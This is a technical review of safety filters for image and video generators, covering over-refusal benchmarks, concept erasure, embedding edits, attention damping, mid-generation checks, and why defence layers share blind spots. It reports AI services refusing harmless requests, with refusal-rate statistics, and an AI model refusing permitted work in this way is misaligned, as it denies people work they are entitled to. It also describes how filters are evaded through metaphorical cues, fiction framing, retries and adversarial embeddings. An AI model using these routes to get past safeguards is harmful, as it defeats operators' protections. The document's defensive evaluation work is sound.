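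*SafeGen-Bench* includes an example that shows why the prompt and the picture should be judged together. A request to make two people hug is innocent for most pairs of people, but with a photograph of two rival presidential candidates it produces a fake political event. The benchmark's example of a picture of hands beside a knife is a weaker argument. The clip is harmless with a prompt about chopping vegetables and harmful with one about self-injury, but a text filter could tell those prompts apart without the picture.

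The researchers tested Llama Guard on the prompts and LlavaGuard on the starting pictures. They report a failure rate of 80 per cent in seven of the ten categories. Llama Guard did better when the prompt itself described the harm. It caught 35 per cent of the prompts about self-harm but none of those about misinformation, because their words look harmless unless one knows who is in the picture.

Llama Guard also did worse in Chinese, catching only 9 per cent of the self-harm prompts after the researchers translated them. Translation made the clips from two of the three open models less harmful, apparently because those models were worse at interpreting the Chinese prompts, but it had almost no effect on clips from the third. A guard therefore needs to work in every language that the generator does.

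Adding up separate scores for the text and the picture wouldn't solve the problem, because each can look harmless when the combination is harmful. The guard has to receive both and predict what the video will show. SafeGen-Bench shows the need for such a guard but doesn't test one, so it doesn't show how well one would work. Its pairs are all meant to produce harmful clips, so it also can't measure how often a guard would block harmless requests, such as one for a hug. The video models it tested date from about 2024.

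### Harmless requests that services refuse

*OVERT*, from May 2025, was the first large benchmark of over-refusal in text-to-image models. Its 4,600 prompts sound dangerous but are harmless. One asks for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft. FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 refused it, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Google's Imagen 3 accepted it. The researchers also wrote harmful counterparts for a sample of the prompts. The table gives the average percentages of harmless and harmful prompts that the services refused.

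| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| DALL·E 3 (developer access) | 18.5 | 57.2 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) | 51.7 | 76.3 |

The researchers found a strong correlation between safety and over-refusal, which they describe as a fundamental trade-off. The table only partly supports this. The developer version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, so a better filter can improve safety and reduce over-refusal at the same time. A filter can also do badly on both measures. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 per cent of the harmless prompts but only 58.4 per cent of the harmful ones.

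These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse, and they ran FLUX1.1 Pro at its lowest tolerance setting. Some refusals may also have been justified, since between 5 and 11 per cent of the supposedly harmless prompts led to pictures that a panel of judge models classified as harmful.

Over-refusal remains a problem on some current services. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 per cent of requests and 44.0 per cent of those about race, compared with 0.3 per cent of all requests for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 also refused neutral prompts, such as one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. Many of the prompts are abstract, and it sometimes answered in text, so part of the gap may come from how it handles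 vague prompts rather than over-refusal.

GPT Image 2 also wrongly refused a request for a map of an escape from a mental hospital, which *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) had included as a harmless task for designers of interactive stories. The benchmark's testers got past some models' refusals by trying again, and past others by adding that the content was fictional. If simply saying that the content is fictional gets a prompt accepted, the filter does little to stop people who are willing to lie, and it still inconveniences honest users.

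Refusal rates also leave out pictures that a safeguard has silently changed. The InGuard paper therefore measured "disturbance", the share of requests that were refused or had their meaning changed even though the prompt and the original picture were safe. A conventional pair of filters disturbed 9.3 to 10.6 per cent of these requests, while InGuard disturbed 2.6 to 4.5 per cent. The two systems used different thresholds, which may explain part of the improvement.

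Even a much lower false positive rate would affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is forbidden and the filter catches 90 per cent of those, it correctly refuses 0.09 per cent of all requests. For at least half of its refusals to be correct, its false positive rate can be no higher than about 0.09 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, a tester would need to run about 3,300 ordinary harmless prompts without a false positive.

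If a filter with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent made its errors at random, a customer who made 200 harmless requests in a month would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong refusal. In practice, the errors cluster around certain subjects, so most customers may never notice the filter, while a nurse who illustrates leaflets about breast cancer is wrongly refused every week.

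## Defences inside the generator and on the finished output

A prompt filter doesn't change the generator, so wording the filter misses can still produce the forbidden picture. Operators can add protection at later stages by altering the generator so that it draws something else, monitoring its internal activity while it works, or checking the finished result more closely. Suppose a service forbids balloons. Its prompt filter might accept "a girl at a fair holds a string that pulls gently upwards", but a generator that could no longer draw balloons would have to put something else on the string.

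### Training the generator to forget

Adversarial training gives the generator a safe response to forbidden requests, including reworded ones. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *T2VShield*, trained video models on harmless prompts x with ordinary videos v, and on forbidden prompts x′ with a warning screen w that reads "This is an unsafe video". Let G be the generator, L the error between the video it makes and the one it should make, and A(x′) a set of slight rewordings of x′. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

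E[L(G(x), v)] + E[max L(G(x̃), w)], with the maximum taken over x̃ in A(x′).

The first term preserves ordinary videos. The second makes the generator practise on the rewording for which its output is furthest from the warning screen. (The paper's account of how it chose rewordings contradicts the formula, because it kept a change when the error became smaller. That would favour the easiest cases.)

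Unlearning uses the harmful videos v′ themselves and minimises

E[L(G(x), v)] − E[L(G(x′), v′)].

Because of the minus sign, training rewards the generator for getting worse at making forbidden videos. The formula doesn't limit how much worse it can get, so training can keep damaging the network after it has stopped producing those videos.

Unlearning for image models is usually called "concept erasure". Yin et al. (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, explain that most of these methods map the forbidden concept to a substitute, and that a badly chosen substitute often damages other concepts. A generator that learned to draw empty sky for "balloon" might also lose the ability to draw soap bubbles. Newer methods repeatedly search for embeddings that bring the concept back and erase those too. *VisualErase* (2026) lists RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO as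 examples of this more robust approach.

Erasure often breaks the link between a word and a picture without removing the model's ability to draw the picture. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), models with aeroplanes erased did not draw them from simple text prompts, but did when researchers supplied a learned embedding or worked backwards from a real photograph. *VisualErase* describes a probe that recovers erased concepts without any text, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that many erasure methods leave traces of the concept. A customer who can only type can't use these probes, but an unfamiliar description may still produce the picture if the model can still draw it.

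### Removing a forbidden direction from the embedding

Retraining is slow, and an operator may have to repeat it for each new rule. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, proposed editing the prompt's embedding instead, which leaves the network unchanged. The method works in four steps:

1. The operator supplies phrases for the forbidden concepts. Their embeddings form the columns of a matrix C, and P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace they span.
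2. For each word i in the prompt, SAFREE averages the embeddings of all the other words. It then computes dᵢ, the length of the part of that average that lies outside the forbidden subspace.
3. If dᵢ is more than 1 per cent above the mean for the other words, leaving out word i moves the prompt unusually far from the forbidden concepts, so SAFREE flags the word.
4. SAFREE removes the forbidden part of the flagged word's embedding and keeps the rest within the space spanned by the prompt, so that it still fits its context.

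In two dimensions, if the horizontal axis stood for balloons, a word at (0.9, 0.4) would move to (0, 0.4). The generator then uses the edited embedding for some denoising steps, and for more of them when the edit is large. SAFREE also weakens some coarse features of the picture as it forms.

Yoon and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. The table compares it with three methods that change the network. TIFA is the share of questions about a prompt's content that a model can answer correctly from the picture.

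| Defence | Adversarial prompts that succeeded, lowest and highest of four sets (%) | TIFA on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–99 | 0.803 |
| SA | 21–62 | 0.776 |
| RECE | 13–68 | 0.787 |
| MACE | 8–18 | 0.711 |
| SAFREE | 11–59 | 0.790 |

MACE was by far the most consistent defence, but it also degraded ordinary pictures the most. SAFREE preserved them much better, but more than half the attack prompts in one set still worked against it. *TEA* (2026) describes the same trade-off across the field, in which training-based erasure risks lowering quality on unrelated prompts, while training-free methods remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

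Step 3 also suggests why SAFREE would struggle with implicit cues. SAFREE flags a word only if it stands out from the others. In the prompt about the girl at the fair, "string", "fair" and "upwards" all hint at a balloon, so removing any one of them changes little. Zhang and colleagues found that most of their metaphorical prompts still succeeded against SAFREE.

### Nine defences on one video model

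In April 2025, Liang and colleagues compared nine defences on the open video model CogVideoX, using 280 adversarial prompts from T2VSafetyBench, 20 in each of 14 categories. They also generated videos from 300 harmless prompts to measure quality.

Their main measure of quality was the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A network called I3D turns each video into a vector. If the two sets of vectors have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

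FVD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

If each video's vector had only one number, FVD would be the squared difference between the averages for real and generated videos, plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. A lower FVD is better. It rises if the generated videos look wrong on average or if they are much less varied than real ones.

| Defence | Requests that succeeded (%) | FVD |
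|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 475 |
| Keyword list on the prompt | 44.1 | 474 |
| Toxicity classifier on the prompt | 54.5 | 48.5 (probably a misprint) |
| Breaking up sensitive words with symbols | 47.3 | 482 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0 | 1,268 |
| Unlearning | 0.1 | 1,470 |
| SAFREE | 55.3 | 475 |
| Image classifier on ten frames | 54.9 | 485 |
| Written description of the clip, then a text classifier | 53.9 | 476 |
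| GPT-4o review of sampled frames | 47.2 | 473 |

The two retraining methods blocked nearly all attacks but badly degraded the model's videos for harmless prompts. Besides the rise in FVD, the similarity between these prompts and their videos fell by about half, from 0.299 to 0.145 with adversarial training and 0.157 with unlearning. The frames still followed one another smoothly. These results would fit a model that had started to produce its warning screen for harmless prompts too, although the paper doesn't check this.

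These extreme results may be largely due to the small scale of the training, which used only 300 harmless videos to preserve the model's other abilities. Most of the forbidden training prompts also came from the same benchmark as the test. On another open model, Open-Sora, adversarial training left a success rate of 34.3 per cent and raised FVD only from 639 to 747. The experiment shows the risk of crude retraining, but not that every form of retraining must wreck a video model.

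The SAFREE result conflicts with other tests. Yoon and colleagues reported that SAFREE cut the share of unsafe videos on CogVideoX-5B from 76 to 30 per cent for sexual prompts, but only from 73 to 64 per cent for racist ones. In the nine-way comparison, it left the FVD unchanged to one decimal place, so it may hardly have altered the videos. SAFREE can only remove concepts that the operator lists, and a list written for sexual content would do little to prevent copyright infringement or misinformation.

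GPT-4o's weak result as a filter is odd because GPT-4o was also the judge. If both roles involved the same clips, the filter accepted about 85 per cent of the clips that the judge classed as unsafe. Liang and colleagues attribute the weakness of output checks to harm that appears in only a few frames. That can't explain this result if the filter and the judge examined the same frames, as the benchmark's procedure implies. The two roles more likely had different instructions or thresholds, so the figure is a poor guide to how well a vision-language model can review video.

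### T2VShield's rewriting and output check

Liang and colleagues built T2VShield to work without access to the generator. Before generation, a vision-language model explains the prompt's apparent meaning and likely intent, lists the risky elements, rewrites them, and checks the new version. A search program guides the rewriting by retrieving similar harmful examples, each with its closest harmless counterpart, from a collection of 860 videos with descriptions.

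The output check examines each clip as a whole, in segments of about 15 frames, and in segments of about 5 frames. Each time, an image detector examines sampled frames while another model writes a description for a text classifier. If the detector or the classifier finds a violation at any scale, the service blocks the clip. Checking short segments should catch a balloon that drifts past for a moment, and a description of the whole clip might reveal an event that no single frame shows.

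T2VShield reduced the attack success rate to 22.4 per cent on CogVideoX. On Open-Sora, it reduced the rate from 52.9 to 17.2 per cent with almost no change in FVD. On three commercial services, the rate fell from 31.3 to 14.7 per cent (Pika), from 28.7 to 14.2 per cent (Luma) and from 75.5 to 9.1 per cent (Kling).

In a test of the separate parts, adding the retrieved examples to the reasoning lowered the success rate from 44.7 to 29.7 per cent. The success rate also varied with the rewriting model, from 33.6 per cent with a model of two billion parameters to just under 20 per cent with two much larger ones.

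T2VShield takes about 17 seconds per video. More seriously, none of the paper's measures counts harmless clips that the output check blocks. Checking many segments, like checking many frames, makes such false alarms more likely. FVD can't reveal them because it measures the quality of clips, not how many reach the user.

### Damping abnormal attention

The generator uses cross-attention to condition the video on the prompt. It computes a query vector for each region of the partly generated video, and a key vector and a value vector for each word. The match between a region's query and a word's key determines how much of the word's value the region receives. These weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√D), where the rows of Q and K are the queries and keys, and D is the number of entries in each query or key vector.

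In *SafeCA*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared this activity for 128 jailbreak prompts and 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two groups grew as denoising went on, most clearly in the deeper layers. SafeCA uses this difference to weaken the effect of suspicious words during generation, without retraining the network.

It first records attention for harmless prompts in 16 layers over the first 60 denoising steps. For each layer and step, it stores the mean, the variance and a threshold τ, such as the 85th percentile. When a new prompt arrives, it calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which a word's attention exceeds the mean, and multiplies the word's key and value by

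g = exp(−0.7 × max(0, z − τ)).

If τ is 1, a word with z = 3 keeps about a quarter of its strength. SafeCA multiplies g by two more factors. One limits attention to a narrow band around the mean, and the other reduces attention when the overall pattern deviates from the directions typical of harmless prompts.

On Open-Sora, attacks succeeded 52.3 per cent of the time with no defence, 29.5 per cent with T2VShield and 23.4 per cent with SafeCA. On CogVideo, the rates were 62.1 per cent with no defence, 34.3 per cent with T2VShield and 27.6 per cent with SafeCA. SafeCA added only 0.1 seconds per video.

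The evidence that SafeCA blocks more attacks than T2VShield is weaker than the evidence for its speed. The gap on Open-Sora is about 17 of 280 prompts, which could be chance, though the gap on CogVideo is similar. T2VShield's own paper reports lower attack success rates on Open-Sora and CogVideoX than SafeCA achieved here. Siyuan Liang is the first author of both papers, so inexperience with T2VShield probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. Different prompt samples or model versions may explain it.

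SafeCA also noticeably changes harmless videos. Frames made from the same prompt with and without it had an average SSIM of 0.34, on a measure of how closely two images match where 1 means identical. This is partly because SafeCA's narrow band is set to extend only 0.2 standard deviations from the mean. If attention followed a normal distribution, about 42 per cent of ordinary values would lie above the band and lose some strength. The altered videos aren't necessarily worse, and motion remained as smooth as before.

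### Checking a half-finished picture

Alibaba's InGuard combines a prompt classifier with two defences inside the image generator. The classifier blocks the worst prompts. If it grades a prompt as only risky, InGuard edits the prompt's embedding with a refined version of SAFREE's projection. InGuard also checks every image partway through generation.

SAFREE either edits a word fully or leaves it alone. InGuard blends the original embedding p with the edited one p̂,

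(1 − γ)p + γp̂,

and γ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the word looks more suspicious. On five open models, this turned between 30 and 68 per cent of unsafe results into safe ones, compared with 21 to 58 per cent for SAFREE, and it altered fewer harmless pictures.

A half-finished picture is still noisy, so the last check uses an estimate of the final result. The generators tested here follow an approximately straight path from noise x₀ to picture x₁:

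xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀.

The network predicts the direction of travel, v = x₁ − x₀. Rearranging gives an estimate of the finished picture at any time t:

x₁ ≈ xₜ + (1 − t)·v.

The generator has already calculated v, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. A classifier checks the estimate after 44 to 50 per cent of the denoising steps, and the service stops generating if the classifier detects a problem, which saves at least half of the denoising on refused requests. At that point, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within two percentage points of the score of a classifier that checked the finished picture.

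With all three parts in place, *InGuard* reports a safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8 per cent. This rate counts every request, including the 44 to 57 per cent that produced safe pictures without any guard. Among the requests that originally produced an unsafe picture, 2.3 to 3.8 per cent still did. A conventional pair of filters around the generator had almost the same safety rate on four of the five models, so InGuard's clearer advantage was disturbing fewer harmless requests.

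The test covered pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. Writing in a picture could not count as a violation, so the test did not measure harmful text on posters or signs. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks rarely evaluate the risks of text in generated pictures.

### Tests with newer cues and determined users

A person who knows about a defence can revise a prompt until it gets through, so a test with older prompts may underestimate how many requests would succeed. T2VShield's test prompts came from a benchmark that predates it. SafeCA was tested on five sets of prompts, including some that a program had optimised for video models, but none were tailored to SafeCA. Between 9.5 and 24.3 per cent of them still succeeded. *Beyond the Safety Tax* likewise tests its correction for image models on two published attacks, and reports 9 per cent unsafe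 pictures for one of them. InGuard has not yet been tested on adversarial rewriting.

*PromptSafe* (2025) reports a test of its defence against an attack adapted to it. The defence adds trained embeddings to prompts and uses a gate that responds to how harmful each prompt seems. When the researchers optimised small changes against the defence, the share of unsafe pictures rose to 9.13 per cent, which they call a clear weakening. Because the attack altered the embeddings directly, it is in one respect harder to defend against than rewording, which can only change the prompt's text. The test doesn't show how the defence would handle a new kind of natural description.

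Neither T2VShield nor SafeCA reports a test on prompts that use sound cues or split a story into scenes. T2VShield came out before the papers on those methods. SafeCA came after them and acknowledges that it may miss complex meanings that emerge over a long stretch of video.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, tested such prompts. Their defence uses only the text, but it predicts what will happen in the video, which an output check would otherwise have to determine. A language model separates the scene from the action and predicts a beginning, a middle and an end. At each stage it scores the risk in the scene itself, in the change from the previous stage, and in what is likely to follow. If the highest of these scores passes the threshold, it rewrites the story only from that stage onwards.

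Suppose a video service bans balloons, and a user asks for a child at a fairground handing a coin to a man beside a helium tank. The prompt mentions nothing forbidden, but the video would probably go on to show the man giving the child a balloon. TrajShield might keep the fairground and have the man hand over a toffee apple instead.

The defence cut success rates on six commercial services to between about 6 and 21 per cent for all the attack methods tested. With it in place, the sound-cue prompts developed by Ying and colleagues succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on Seedance and 18.1 per cent on Kling. Without it, they succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time on Sora 2. This is good evidence that a language model can predict much of what sounds and scenes imply.

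The evidence for TrajShield is weaker on false alarms and determined users. The harmless prompts were 300 descriptions of everyday activities, which are much less likely to trigger false alarms than a tense film scene or a news report. The attacks also predate TrajShield, so they weren't designed to make it predict wrongly. Zou and colleagues suggest adding checks inside the generator and on the finished video, which would help when the generator produces something other than the predicted story.

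### When layers fail together

Two layers that each miss 10 per cent of forbidden requests will let 1 per cent past both only if their errors are independent.

Suppose instead that 90 per cent of requests for balloons are easy to recognise and each layer misses 2 per cent of those. The other 10 per cent are indirect, and each layer misses 82 per cent of them. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall:

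0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10.

But the share that gets past both is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 per cent.

A third layer with the same weakness would lower the combined miss rate only to 5.5 per cent, whereas multiplying the three miss rates would predict 0.1 per cent.

With the generator Z-Image-Turbo, InGuard let through more unsafe requests than the error rates of its separate defences would predict. Of the flagged prompts that originally gave unsafe results, 33.0 per cent still did after InGuard edited the embedding. In a separate test, its check on half-finished pictures missed 4.4 per cent of unsafe ones. Together, the two defences should have let through at most about 1.5 per cent of the originally unsafe requests, and fewer after direct refusals, but the actual figure was 3.6 per cent. Errors in the automatic labels may account for some of the difference. But pictures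 that remain unsafe after editing are probably subtler than those in the separate test, so the check would miss a larger share of them.

The results for metaphorical prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also suggest that different filters tend to miss the same prompts. If the four filters' errors were independent, at most 18 per cent of these prompts would have succeeded against all four together, given their success rates against each filter separately. The actual figure was 25 per cent.

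Defence layers don't always miss the same requests. In T2VShield's test of its components, adding the output check to a basic rewriter lowered the attack success rate from 51.1 to 42.2 per cent, so the check missed about 83 per cent of the unsafe clips that got past the rewriter. With the full rewriter alone, the rate was 29.7 per cent. If the check had missed the same proportion of those clips, adding it would have lowered the rate to 24.5 per cent, but the measured rate was 22.4 per cent. The difference is about six requests out of 280, so the two layers' errors look roughly independent in this test.

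The layers of a system can also depend on one another. InGuard edits an embedding only if its first classifier flags the prompt, so a prompt that the classifier wrongly grades as harmless also skips the second defence. The check on the half-finished picture still applies. To measure the whole system's miss rate, an operator therefore has to send the same forbidden requests through every layer in order and count the unsafe results that reach the user.
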